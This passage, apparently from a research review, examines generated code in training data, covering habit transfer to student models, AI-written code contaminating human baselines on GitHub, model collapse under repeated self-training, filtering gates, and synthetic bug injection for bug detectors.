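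The experiment would also measure how strongly habits transfer. If the generators show a habit at rates $g_A$ and $g_B$, and their students show it at rates $s_A$ and $s_B$, the transferred share is $(s_A - s_B)/(g_A - g_B)$. For example, if the generators' rates are 60% and 20% and the students' rates are 48% and 20%, the transferred share is 0.7. Influences that raise both students' rates by the same amount, such as pre-training, cancel out. If the developers mixed a share $k$ of generated code with the same human code in both training sets, the mixture calculation predicts a transferred share of $k$, ignoring any effect of context or sampling.

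*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct used numbered "Step" headings in every one of 200 mathematics answers. In code, one could similarly count a generator's standard comments or error messages.

Human solutions are often longer, so the researchers could match the number of tasks or the number of tokens, but not both, and should try each. They should also test the students several times during training, because *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that traits can appear briefly and then fade. It also found that even training on data from a teacher with no particular preference can shift a student's preferences. For agents, all the models would have to run in the same version of one scaffold.

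No published study seems to have run the whole experiment on code, but two have run parts of it. Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, compared human and generated solutions as training data for one base model with 7 billion parameters, and the resulting pass@1 scores were within one point of each other. This is evidence that generated solutions can replace human ones without lowering scores. The comparison didn't measure style, though, and the cleaned DeepSeek-Coder model showed that students with the same score can have very different habits.

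In *Compete then Collaborate*, Kim (2026) had Claude, OpenAI's Codex and xAI's Grok solve the same 197 problems, then trained copies of Qwen2.5-Coder on each set of solutions. The study used no human solutions. Before this training, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 76.7% of 150 held-out MBPP problems. Its copies solved 74.0% after training on Claude's solutions, 70.0% after Codex's and 69.3% after Grok's. The best and worst copies differed by only seven problems, too few to rank the generators with any confidence. Kim concludes that imitation passes on style more than ability, but the study measured only whether the programs passed their tests. The tasks and tests are public but the generators' solutions are not, so counting the copies' habits would require generating the solutions again.

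## Generated code in public repositories

Most of the comparisons so far took their human code from public repositories, which no longer contain only human code. According to GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), the annual report of the largest code-hosting site, agents started more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March. (A pull request is a proposed change that others can review before it enters a project.)

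A mixed baseline makes generated code look more human than it is. Suppose a share $k$ of a supposedly human sample is really generated, and pattern $i$ has probability $h_i$ in human code and $g_i$ in generated code. A researcher who compares generated code with this sample measures a gap of

$$g_i - \bigl[(1-k)h_i + k g_i\bigr] = (1-k)(g_i - h_i).$$

In the earlier example, 60% of human names and 90% of generated names are snake_case, a gap of 30 points. If 40% of the baseline is generated, its snake_case share rises to 72% and the gap shrinks to 18 points. The total variation distance shrinks by the same factor. Human and generated code could therefore appear to converge in studies repeated over several years, even if neither has changed.

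### What a pull request count measures

GitHub's 40% figure is the share of pull requests whose first draft came from a detectable agent, not the share of code on the site that models wrote (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). A pull request may fix a typo or add a whole module, and people can revise or reject it. The report's totals also generally include private repositories, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), while many training sets contain only public code.

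A training corpus also accumulates over many years. If developers had added the same amount of code in each of ten years, and 40% of the last year's code but none of the earlier code was generated, the whole corpus would be 4% generated. If the last year had added as much code as the previous nine together, the share would be 20%. Activity is growing fast enough to affect the share. GitHub counted 34.3 billion commits (saved sets of changes) in the year to September 2026, up from 12.9 billion the year before. Filters also change the share. A linter filter like SwallowCode's, for instance, might keep a larger fraction of generated files than of human-written ones because the generated files are tidier.

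The 40% could also be too low, because GitHub can count only the agents it detects. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) explains that some agents use their own accounts and others sign their commits, but many work under the developer's name and leave no trace. GitHub counted 110 million pull requests from agents in September, about six times as many as in March. Together with the percentages, this implies that pull requests without a detected agent rose from about 90 million to as many as 165 million in six months. It seems unlikely that people wrote that much more by hand, so undetected agents probably account for some of the increase.

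Declared AI use is much lower in the packages that other software depends on most. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) searched 5,682 such repositories for explicit signs of AI involvement and found them in 0.48% of commits in August 2025 and 5.32% in July 2026. The rate was 4.13% over the first half of 2026. The firm RedMonk looked for fewer kinds of sign in fifteen large projects and found a rate under 1% for the same months. aiworld.eu (2026) found that the share of pull requests with an agent as co-author in a million critical repositories rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. A corpus of established libraries probably contains much less generated code than one that includes every new repository.

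### Style trends in research code

If generated code is entering repositories, its habits should become more common there. In *code_transformed*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in 22,074 GitHub repositories linked to research papers from 2020 to 2025. The share of Python function names in snake_case rose from 40.7% in early 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025.

To find out what models prefer, the researchers had six of them solve programming-contest problems, either from the description alone or by revising a correct human solution from before 2020. They then compared the models' habits with the trends on GitHub:

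| Feature | Models compared with people | Trend on GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| snake_case function names, Python | More | Up |
| Length of function names, Python | Longer | Up |
| Single-letter variables, Python | Mostly fewer | Down |
| snake_case names, C and C++ | More | Up |
| Length of variable names, C and C++ | Longer | Down |

Most of the naming trends match, but the last one goes in the opposite direction, and the share of comments showed no clear trend in either language. The matches are also not independent. Xu and colleagues classify a one-word name such as `train` as lowercase, so a programmer who writes `train_model` instead raises both the snake_case share and the average length.

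The earlier mixture calculation shows how much generated code would account for the whole rise. Suppose people wrote all the code of early 2023 and their habits then stayed the same. If a generator uses snake_case for a share $g$ of function names, the generated share $k$ must satisfy $0.407 + k(g - 0.407) = 0.498$. Then $k$ is 15% if the generator always uses snake_case and 31% if it does so 70% of the time. Neither figure is absurd for 2025, but the rise could also have several other causes.

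Python's official style guide recommended snake_case long before language models existed, and automatic checkers enforce it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the trends predate the models. The sample also changes from quarter to quarter, because each paper brings in a new repository. Between the first and second quarters of 2025, the number of Python repositories from computer science rose from 520 to 777, while the number from other fields fell from 323 to 116. If the fields name things differently, the overall average can change even if no programmer changes habits. The changing mix of fields can't fully explain the rise in snake_case, though, because it rose in both groups.

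A variable name can also become more common because more people are writing the kind of code that uses it. The name `max_length` has become more common on GitHub, and models use it more than people did. But it is also a setting in popular libraries for running language models, so it would have spread through research code anyway as more researchers worked on such models.

Xu and colleagues suggest that programmers may also be adopting the models' style in code they write themselves. Their data cannot distinguish this effect from the presence of generated code in the repositories. Either would make the human baseline more similar to generated code.

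### Files that credit a model

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, identified individual files by relying on developers who credit a model in a comment, for example with "generated by ChatGPT". They built their dataset in four steps:

1. Search GitHub for code files with comments that mention tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. This produced 44,616 files.
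2. Use rules to keep comments that credit the tool with writing code, and drop those that mention it for another reason, such as a program that calls ChatGPT. This left 8,141 files.
3. Have a language model judge the unclear cases, which added 10,713 files, and label the rest by hand.
4. For each AI file, pick two human files in the same language from the same repository, of similar length if possible.

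The result was 19,816 AI files and 36,467 human ones. In spot checks, 88 of 100 files accepted by the rules and 85 of 100 accepted by the model were labelled correctly. The human labels are less certain, because the files come from repositories where someone is known to use AI and may not always say so. If a share $e$ of the AI files is actually human and a share $c$ of the human files is actually generated, the measured difference is $(1 - e - c)$ times the true one, provided the mislabelled files are typical of their true class. With $e = 13\%$ and an assumed $c$ of 20%, the measured difference would be about two thirds of the true one.

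| Average | AI files | Human files |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code per file | 171 | 132 |
| Functions per file | 6.6 | 11.7 |
| Statements per function | 8.2 | 5.6 |
| Cyclomatic complexity per function | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Comments, as a share of all lines | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Lines that also occur in another file | 17.2% | 24.5% |
| High-severity security warnings per 1,000 lines | 0.93 | 0.46 |

The AI functions in Mao and colleagues' sample are longer than the human ones, but in Improta and colleagues' experiment the generated functions were about half as long as the human ones. The models in that experiment were given little more than a docstring. The developers in Mao and colleagues' sample could describe the project, ask for additions and edit the answer, and they chose what to keep. The human files in that sample also come from the same repositories as the AI files, rather than from a general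 collection.

Mao and colleagues interpret the lower duplication as a sign that AI code reuses less, but a project can reuse a helper function by calling it, which doesn't duplicate its lines as copying would. The human set is also nearly twice as large and has up to two files from a repository for every AI file, which may make matches more likely.

The security gap comes largely from JavaScript, where AI files had 4.0 high-severity warnings per 1,000 lines and human files had 1.1. In Python the rates were close (0.55 and 0.45), and in TypeScript the human files had ten times as many as the AI files.

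Mao and colleagues also compared the commits that the files came from. Commits with AI code changed an average of 93 files, compared with 345 for other commits, though a few very large commits dominate both averages. Commits with AI code were less likely to fall in the 30 days before a release (62% against 69%), which the researchers interpret as caution when stability matters.

Within 90 days of the commit, developers had changed 2.0% of the AI files and 0.3% of the human ones. Mao and colleagues see this as a maintenance burden that appears later. The difference might also reflect the age of the files, since developers usually edit new files more than established ones and the matching did not account for age. Because about 98% of the AI files went unchanged in that period, most human revision of this code must happen before the commit, and anyone who collects it for training gets it nearly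 as committed.

The sample leaves out everyone who uses a model without mentioning it, and most of the credits are to ChatGPT. It probably represents code that people pasted from a chat window better than code written by today's agents.

### A detector that finds the opposite

While declared AI use was rising, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, found that code that looks generated was becoming rarer. They examined eight well-known projects each October from 2021 to 2025 with DetectCodeGPT, which alters a program's spacing and measures how much less probable the program becomes under a language model. The share of code it flagged as likely generated fell in half of the projects:

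| Project | October 2021 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Go-github | 82% | 70% |
| Guava | 57% | 38% |
| Kafka | 41% | 26% |
| Act | 11% | 22% |

Act was the only project with a substantial increase. In five of the eight projects, tests were the largest category of flagged code.

The 2021 figures can't be right as estimates of AI use. Coding assistants had barely come out by then, so nearly all of the 82% in Go-github must be false alarms. Ji and colleagues agree, and use the early figures only as a starting point for measuring change. But false alarms can reverse the direction of a trend too. Let $p$ be the true generated share, $t$ the share of generated code that the detector flags, and $u$ the share of human code that it flags. The total flagged share is

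$$f = tp + u(1-p) = u - (u-t)p.$$

If the detector flags human code more often than generated code ($u > t$), then $f$ *falls* as generated code spreads. Suppose that all the code in Go-github was human in 2021, so $u$ was 82%. At least three different situations would then produce the 70% of 2025:

| True generated share in 2025 | Generated code flagged | Human code flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
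| 0% | – | 70% | 70% |
| 40% | 52% | 82% | 70% |
| 40% | 100% | 50% | 70% |

In the first row, people have merely written less repetitive code. In the second, newer models write code that the detector often misses, a possibility Ji and colleagues raise themselves. In the third, the detector catches all generated code, but human code has changed. We cannot tell these cases apart from the flagged share alone.

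The concentration of flagged code in tests also suggests false alarms. Ji and colleagues describe the flagged tests as highly repetitive, full of fixed data and near-identical loops. People have always written tests like that, and such code is very predictable whoever writes it. A detector that flags predictable code will also flag copies, which would explain why the study seems to contradict Mao and colleagues on duplication. In five of the projects, at least 90% of the flagged files contained code that also appeared elsewhere in the project.

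Ji and colleagues tested their result by changing the detector's threshold. When they lowered it by 20%, the detector flagged more than 90% of the code in every project. Most of the declines remained at the normal and higher thresholds, so the researchers consider the trend fairly robust. But they can't tell which flagged files a model wrote by changing the threshold. To find out, they would need code of known origin from the same projects and years.

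### Merged code as real practice

A patch that a developer requests from an agent, corrects and merges is generated code, but it is also part of real software practice. It differs from raw model output because people have selected it. Suppose a habit appears in a share $g$ of an agent's functions, and reviewers accept a share $a$ of the functions with the habit and a share $b$ of those without it. Among the accepted functions, the habit's share is

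$$g' = \frac{ga}{ga + (1-g)b}.$$

The earlier generator wraps 60% of its functions in a block that catches every error. If reviewers accept half of those functions and 90% of the others, the habit still appears in 45% of merged functions, far above the assumed human rate of 10%. If reviewers don't mind the habit, $a = b$ and its share stays at 60%. Review should therefore reduce the faults that reviewers look for more than it reduces the generator's habits in naming or layout.

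The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests, so careful review can be a strong filter. But everyday review may be getting weaker. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in open-source repositories for AI research and development, human comments per thousand lines had fallen by June 2026 to 36% of their early-2024 rate on pull requests that used AI, and to 46% on the others. Meanwhile, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted had grown by a median of 183%. That growth alone would have cut the rate to about 35% if reviewers had written the same number of comments as before, so they may be spreading the same attention over more code.

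Acceptance rates are hard to interpret. aiworld.eu found that maintainers of critical projects now reject a smaller share of contributions, which could mean that the code has improved or that maintainers check it less thoroughly. The difference matters for later models because developers may train them on the merged code.

### Choosing a human baseline

No available baseline is at once current, large and free of generated code:

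| Baseline | Main advantage | Main loss |
|---|---|---|
| Code from before 2022 | Very little of it comes from language models | Current libraries, language features and habits |
| Current code with no AI label | Up to date and plentiful | Certainty about who wrote it |
| Current code that a detector classifies as human | Removes some undeclared generated code | Predictable human code, such as tests |
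| New code by people working under supervision | Current, with a known origin | Scale, and the history of an old project |
| All current merged code | Represents what developers now accept | Independence from the generators |

Code from before 2022 is the best large baseline for detecting inheritance, because language models had little chance to influence it. Researchers would have to retrieve each repository as it was then, since someone may have edited it with an agent later. A cutoff before 2021 would be safer, as the first assistants appeared that year. But comparing human code from 2021 with generated code from 2026 mixes the generator's habits with five years of change in programming. Models have probably also trained on much of the old public code, so they may predict it better than human code they haven't seen.

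The two ways of cleaning current code have opposite biases. Relying on labels leaves undeclared generated code in the baseline, which makes the gap look smaller. Relying on a detector removes the most predictable human code, which makes the baseline look too varied and the gap look larger. A study that used both would at least show how much its result depends on the choice of method.

To find out whether a model's code fits into today's projects, researchers should compare it with current merged code, including code that agents wrote, because a new function has to work with the code around it, whoever wrote it. But this baseline is a poor test of whether a model has inherited generators' habits, because a habit that generators have already spread through public repositories would count as normal practice.

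A small sample of new human code could show whether code from before 2022 is still a good baseline. Researchers could ask programmers to complete current tasks without AI, then count the same habits in the new and old code. If the frequencies agree, the old code can still represent human practice on those habits. If they differ, programming may have changed for reasons unrelated to AI, or the programmers may have picked up the models' style, as Xu and colleagues suspect.

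## What happens when models are trained repeatedly on their own code

If a model's output becomes the training data for its successor, small losses can build up from round to round. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known account, and it defines *model collapse* as a degenerative process in which each generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. A model loses rare patterns in early collapse, and by late collapse its output has little variety and barely resembles the original data.

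### How rare patterns disappear

Shumailov and colleagues name three sources of error: finite samples, models that can't represent the data exactly, and imperfect training. Finite samples alone are enough to cause collapse. Suppose a model writes 5,000 functions and uses a certain workaround for an old library in one of every 2,500, on average. A second model learns the frequencies in those 5,000 functions perfectly and writes 5,000 more. A third model learns from those, and so on.

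The first set contains the workaround twice on average, but the chance that it contains none is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2500}\right)^{5000} \approx e^{-2} \approx 0.135.$$

In general, if one set contains $k$ copies of the workaround, the next contains none with a probability of about $e^{-k}$. Once the workaround is missing, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and it can't return:

| Rounds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
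|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the workaround is gone | 14% | 28% | 39% | 54% | 71% |

A model that started with 1,000 equally rare workarounds would lose about 540 of them in five rounds. The average frequency across all 1,000 stays the same because the surviving workarounds become more common. After ten rounds, a survivor appears about seven times per 5,000 functions. A pattern that appears in half of all functions is much less likely to disappear, since its share typically moves by only 0.7 percentage points per round.

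Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model from Meta on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation on text generated by the previous one. Later generations predicted real text less well. They produced more of the sequences to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some that it would never produce. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in every generation's training data, predictions worsened only slightly, but they also trained those models for twice as many passes over the data.

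### What a gate does

Developers can put a *gate* between rounds, a rule that decides which generated samples enter the next training set. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, describe its effect with a formula. Let $p(c \mid x)$ be the probability that the model writes program $c$ for task $x$, and $r(x,c)$ the probability that the gate accepts it. The accepted programs then have the distribution

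$$q(c \mid x) = \frac{p(c \mid x)\,r(x,c)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{c'} p(c' \mid x)\,r(x,c'),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the share of all attempts at the task that the gate accepts.

Suppose a model solves a task in 30% of its attempts, and the gate accepts 90% of the correct programs and 10% of the wrong ones. Then $Z = 0.27 + 0.07 = 0.34$, and $0.27/0.34$, or 79%, of the accepted programs are correct. If 79% of the next model's programs are also correct and the gate remains as accurate, 97% of the programs accepted in the second round are correct.

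Suppose the gate accepts every program the model writes with the same probability $\kappa$. Then $Z = \kappa$ and $q = p\kappa/\kappa = p$, so training proceeds as if there were no gate. This holds even if the gate rejects 90% of programs at random. Song and colleagues prove that a model reviewing its own code reaches this state if it comes to accept all the programs it is likely to write with equal probability, which they call rubber-stamping.

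A gate can also filter strictly for one property without filtering for another. A compile gate removes programs with syntax errors, but it doesn't change the share of correct programs among those that compile.

### Five rounds on four code models

Song and colleagues tried several gates on four open models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. Each experiment had five rounds with the same steps:

1. The model generates code from a fixed set of prompts.
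2. A gate selects 5,000 samples.
3. The researchers fine-tune the model on these samples for 3,000 steps, and the resulting model starts the next round.

They compared training without a gate with four alternatives:

- *Compile:* accept code that Python can compile.
- *Quality:* accept code that has at least 50 tokens and isn't too repetitive.
- *Perplexity:* generate 20,000 samples and keep the quarter that the model itself finds most predictable.
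- *Self-scoring:* generate 20,000 samples and keep the quarter with the highest $\log P(\text{good}) - \log P(\text{bad})$, where the model itself supplies both probabilities.

The compile and quality gates are external, meaning that their rules stay fixed as the model changes. Song and colleagues call them "human-style" gates, although no people reviewed the code. The table gives pass@1 in percent on HumanEval+ and on MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more thorough tests:

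| HumanEval+ / MBPP+ | Start | No gate | Compile | Quality | Perplexity | Self-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1B) | 17.1 / 29.4 | 7.3 / 1.9 | 7.9 / 3.4 | 6.1 / 6.9 | 6.1 / 3.2 | 10.4 / 5.8 |
| StarCoder2 (3B) | 27.4 / 49.2 | 10.4 / 17.2 | 8.5 / 7.4 | 9.1 / 9.8 | 8.5 / 11.4 | 12.2 / 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5B) | 37.2 / 58.2 | 4.3 / 8.2 | 9.8 / 12.7 | 8.5 / 9.8 | 8.5 / 10.1 | 12.2 / 7.1 |
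| Code Llama (7B) | 28.7 / 38.8 | 13.4 / 21.4 | 17.1 / 9.0 | 11.0 / 13.2 | 13.4 / 17.5 | 15.9 / 14.8 |

Every model lost much of its ability under every policy. Qwen2.5-Coder started with the highest scores. Without a gate, it fell the furthest on HumanEval+, and its score on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems, fell from 23.8% to zero.

### External gates against self-review

Song and colleagues conclude that stable repeated training needs verification from outside the model. Their proof explains how self-review could fail, but their scores don't show that external gates work better. The self-scoring gate finished highest on HumanEval+ for three of the four models, but lowest on MBPP+ for two of those three. Having no gate beat both external gates for StarCoder2 on both benchmarks and for Code Llama on MBPP+.

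Many of these differences may be due to chance. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, so Qwen2.5-Coder's final scores of 4.3%, 9.8% and 12.2% correspond to 7, 16 and 20 solved problems. The tables give only one run per condition. The researchers also tested the compile gate with some of its decisions randomly reversed. The model kept 23% of its initial HumanEval score with the intact gate, 4% with 5% of decisions reversed, and 26% with 20% reversed. A gate shouldn't improve as it makes more mistakes, so results probably vary a lot between runs.

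The self-scoring gate doesn't exactly meet the proof's condition, because it always rejects three quarters of the samples. Song and colleagues report that its scores rose while the models got worse. That alone wouldn't weaken the gate, since only the ranking of the samples matters, but the ranking seems to have been poor. In Qwen2.5-Coder's fifth round, 32.0% of the samples the gate accepted passed an execution check, compared with 33.4% of the samples in the run without a gate.

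The compile gate raised that figure to 89.8%, but running without an obvious failure is a low standard. In a separate check of 500 programs from the first round of a compile-gated run, 88.2% passed under a relaxed rule that tolerated missing libraries, but only 12.0% ran to the end without any error. Neither external gate tested whether a program did what the prompt asked, so the experiment can't show how well an external test of correctness would work.

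Compounding also can't explain the losses in the first round, when no model had yet trained on the output of an already retrained model. In 19 of the 20 combinations of model and policy, that round accounted for more than half of the total drop in HumanEval+ score. Without a gate, SantaCoder's training loss in the first round was only about 0.06, so the model may have largely memorised its 5,000 samples. The researchers didn't fine-tune the same models on 5,000 human-written functions for the same number of steps, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from the generated code and how much from the fine-tuning itself.

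Another study, *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), shows that a first round without a correctness check doesn't have to do harm. Six models each wrote one solution to each of about 10,000 contest problems. The researchers removed only empty answers and single-line stubs, then fine-tuned each model on its own solutions. All six improved on LiveCodeBench. Qwen3-30B-Instruct rose from 42.4% to 55.3%, while adjusting the original model's temperature raised its score to 43.5% at most. The share of hard problems it solved at least once in five attempts rose from 31.1% to 54.1%, so the model hadn't just settled on one kind of answer.

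Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to how they sampled the solutions. At some points in a program only one token is right, such as the value after `if n ==`, while at others several are reasonable, because a loop and a recursive call could both work. Their sampling settings cut off unlikely tokens, and training on the resulting solutions suppressed mistakes where only one token was right while keeping useful alternatives elsewhere. The same kind of setting removed camelCase in the earlier example, so it could raise contest scores and still eliminate a rare but legitimate convention. The study covers one round, which leaves open whether the gains would last through five.

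### Keeping the old data

Song and colleagues trained their models on a new set of generated code each round, with no human code from earlier rounds, so human code could influence later models only through what remained in their weights. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that replacing the old data each round is unrealistic because data on the internet accumulates. They trained several series of small language models on short stories, starting from a new model each time. In one series, stories from the latest model replaced the previous data. In another, the researchers added them to all the earlier data.

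For a model with 9 million parameters, the loss on test stories started at 1.82. By the fourth model it had risen to 2.39 with replacement and fallen to 1.74 with accumulation. Accumulation's larger training set didn't explain the difference, because replacement with equally large sets of new stories still raised the loss to 2.18. Lower sampling temperatures made replacement far worse, and by the tenth model the loss was 2.91 at a temperature of 1 and 9.85 at 0.3.

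The researchers explain the difference with linear regression. Each round fits a line (or its equivalent in $d$ dimensions) to $T$ points whose values come from the previous fit plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. With replacement, each round adds a full dose of error. With accumulation, the data from round $i$ makes up only $1/i$ of the training set, so its noise moves the fit by $1/i$ as much and adds $1/i^2$ as much squared error. After $n$ rounds,

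$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\,n, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \le \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}.$$

| Error, as a multiple of the first round's | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| Replacement with growing sets | 2.3 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Accumulation | 1.46 | 1.55 | 1.63 |

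Accumulation also prevents the complete loss of the workaround in the earlier example, because the original functions that contain it stay in the training set. But a limit on average error doesn't guarantee that a model will keep using rare patterns. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with images of faces, the model trained on accumulated data still produced the main kinds of variation but seemed to stop generating details such as glasses. Its error also kept rising slowly. The story experiment is also weaker evidence about human data because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories.

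Song and colleagues tried something closer to keeping human data by adding 5% fresh, verified samples to each round, but it didn't help. The model kept 18% of its initial score, compared with 25% with the gate alone and 36% with neither the gate nor fresh samples. This suggests that a small amount of fresh data can't make up for an otherwise damaging training procedure, though the results vary too much to show that fresh data is harmful.

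### Gates that test correctness

Keeping old data limits the damage from bad samples, while a good gate removes them. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, calculate how good the gate has to be in a simple case where every question has two possible answers. Let $p$ be the share of generated answers that are wrong, $\phi$ the chance that the gate keeps a correct answer and $\psi$ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. Correct answers outnumber wrong ones after filtering if $(1-p)\phi > p\psi$, or

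$$p < p_\star = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}.$$

With unlimited data, their model learns the right rule perfectly below this breakdown point and the exact opposite above it. Without a gate, the breakdown point is 50%. A gate that keeps 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones raises it to 90%, so even a generator that is usually wrong can produce a useful training set. These thresholds don't carry over directly to code, where a program can be wrong in many different ways, but they show that an imperfect gate can still be useful.

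Feng and colleagues also trained a model to calculate eigenvalues, which are properties of matrices. Its first answer was accurate to within 1% for 20.2% of matrices. At least one of its 50 leading candidates was that accurate for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate it rated most probable was that accurate for only 19.2%. The model could produce good answers, but probability, which Song and colleagues' perplexity gate relies on, was a poor way to pick them out. A new model trained on 10 million unchecked answers from the first model did worse than that model. With a perfect checker, accuracy nearly doubled.

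The strongest evidence for code comes from Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*. They had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write complete projects for the game engine Godot, and accepted only those that launched without an error. In each round, they started again from the base model and trained it on the accepted projects plus the same 111 reference projects. On kinds of game excluded from training, the share of projects that launched rose from 8.8% to 13.6%, 30.9% and then 42.2% over three rounds. The share rose in the same way in three more runs with different random seeds.

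A weaker gate, which only opened and closed each project, accepted 887 of 888 candidates, but only 73 of them passed the strict launch test. Training on the candidates it accepted left the launch rate at 8.6%, about where it started.

The launch test helped here, while the similar compile test did little for Song and colleagues, partly because the launch test rejected a far larger share of the code. It rejected 92% of the first model's projects, all because of parse errors, whereas the compile test rejected about 10% of Qwen2.5-Coder's samples in the fifth round. Zhou and colleagues also measured success mainly by whether projects launched, which is what their test selected for. The gain wasn't limited to launching, though. The share of projects that both launched and followed their brief, as scored by a separate judge model, rose from 5.0% to 14.4%.

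Zhou and colleagues then tested correctness directly on APPS, a set of programming-contest problems. A smaller Qwen3 model initially solved 20.4% of the test problems. The researchers trained copies of it for one round on 1,300 of its own programs, always alongside the same reference solutions:

| Programs accepted | Change in pass@1 | Change in problems solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
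| Pass all tests | +5.2 points | +3.3 points |
| Pass at least half, but not all | +2.1 points | not given here |
| Valid syntax, but fail at least one test | −0.1 points | −3.2 points |

The last row is closest to Song and colleagues' compile gate. Pass@1 didn't collapse, even though every generated program was wrong, which suggests that the steep losses in Song and colleagues' work depended on the training procedure. But the model solved fewer different problems in eight attempts, an early loss of variety that pass@1 alone would not have shown.

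In a follow-up with a cleaner comparison, the gain was almost exactly proportional to the share of accepted programs that passed all tests. It was 7.4 points when all of them did, 3.6 when half did and 1.9 when a quarter did. Rejecting good programs reduced the gain very little as long as enough remained to fill the training set. Developers who can generate plenty of code should therefore prefer a filter that is too strict to one that is too lenient.

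Models can sometimes filter their own training data usefully. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), Qwen3 models improved at mathematics, science and coding after training on answers they had generated and checked themselves, without running any code. The paper warns that such training can reinforce systematic mistakes. Feng and colleagues found that a Llama-2 model improved at summarising news when it trained on summaries it had selected from its own output, while selection by the stronger Llama-3 worked about as well as choosing at random. They suggest that the Llama-2 model selected examples that were easier for it to learn from, and that it gained new information from articles it hadn't trained on before. A filter separate from the generator is therefore not always necessary, and may not help. To help, a filter has to select better samples, which a test suite does more reliably than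 a model judging its own work.

### Which assumptions match real training

Few companies disclose enough to show how closely these experiments resemble their practice, but developers don't usually throw away their human data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues point out that Meta's training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for the first Llama to 15 trillion for Llama 3, presumably combining old and new data. Pre-training is closer to accumulation than to replacement, even though agents now open a large share of pull requests on GitHub. Fine-tuning is closer to replacement because developers often use only generated examples, but they can return to a base model trained on human code instead of continuing from the last fine-tuned model.

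If each round contained 5 million functions instead of 5,000, the workaround from the first example would appear about 2,000 times, and chance alone would almost never remove it. Sampling settings and filters could still remove it at any scale, because they exclude rare patterns systematically.

The gates also differ between training stages. Reinforcement learning with a test suite resembles Zhou and colleagues' strict gate, because it makes attempts that pass the tests more likely. Filters for pre-training code more often check syntax and style, as Song and colleagues' external gates did. Review before merging may be a stronger gate for code in public repositories, but the worry about self-review applies if a similar model does the reviewing.

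Even a perfect test of correctness doesn't preserve variety, because a habit that makes functions slightly more likely to pass becomes more common with every round. Suppose that 10% of a model's functions use a catch-all error handler, and that 60% of these pass the tests, compared with 50% of the others. If each round's training data replaces the previous round's, and the model reproduces that data exactly, the odds of the habit are multiplied by 1.2 each round. Its share reaches 22% after five rounds and 41% after ten, even though every program in the training sets has passed its tests.

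## Injected bugs and synthetic repair tasks

Models learn to find or repair bugs from broken programs, but bugs with known fixes are scarce. Developers therefore often break working code, which gives them an *injected bug* whose location and fix they already know. The risk of this method is clearest in bug detectors from before coding agents. They often exceeded 90% accuracy on injected bugs, but on real repositories fewer than 10% of their warnings were correct. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) traces the drop to differences between injected bugs and real ones.

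They studied mistakes that involve only one or two tokens, such as using the wrong variable. One of their detectors started from CuBERT, a model pre-trained on code. It learned from equal numbers of correct functions and functions in which a program had replaced a variable at random. The researchers then ran three tests:

1. On new functions with bugs injected in the same way, the detector was almost perfect.
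2. With real bugs from GitHub in place of the injected ones, its *recall* (the share of buggy functions it flags) fell by 56 percentage points. Its *precision* (the share of its warnings that are correct) fell by 7.
3. With a large amount of correct code added to the real bugs, its precision was only 3%.

### Unrealistic bugs and unrealistic proportions

Injected bugs differ from real ones in kind, and balanced training sets also make bugs far too common. A worked example separates the two effects. Suppose a detector flags 90% of buggy functions and 5% of correct ones. On balanced data it is right about 92.5% of functions, which looks excellent. If a share $\pi$ of all functions is buggy, $r$ is the recall and $f$ the share of correct functions that the detector flags, then

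$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

The table gives the precision of this detector, and of one whose recall is 56 points lower, as in the test with real bugs:

| | Half of all functions are buggy | One function in 200 is buggy |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of 90% | 95% | 8% |
| Recall of 34% | 87% | 3% |

When bugs are rare, a detector has very low precision even if it finds 90% of them. When the bugs are realistic, it loses most of its recall, but its precision on balanced data barely changes. Unrealistic bugs therefore mainly lead to missed bugs, while an unrealistic proportion of buggy code mainly leads to false alarms.

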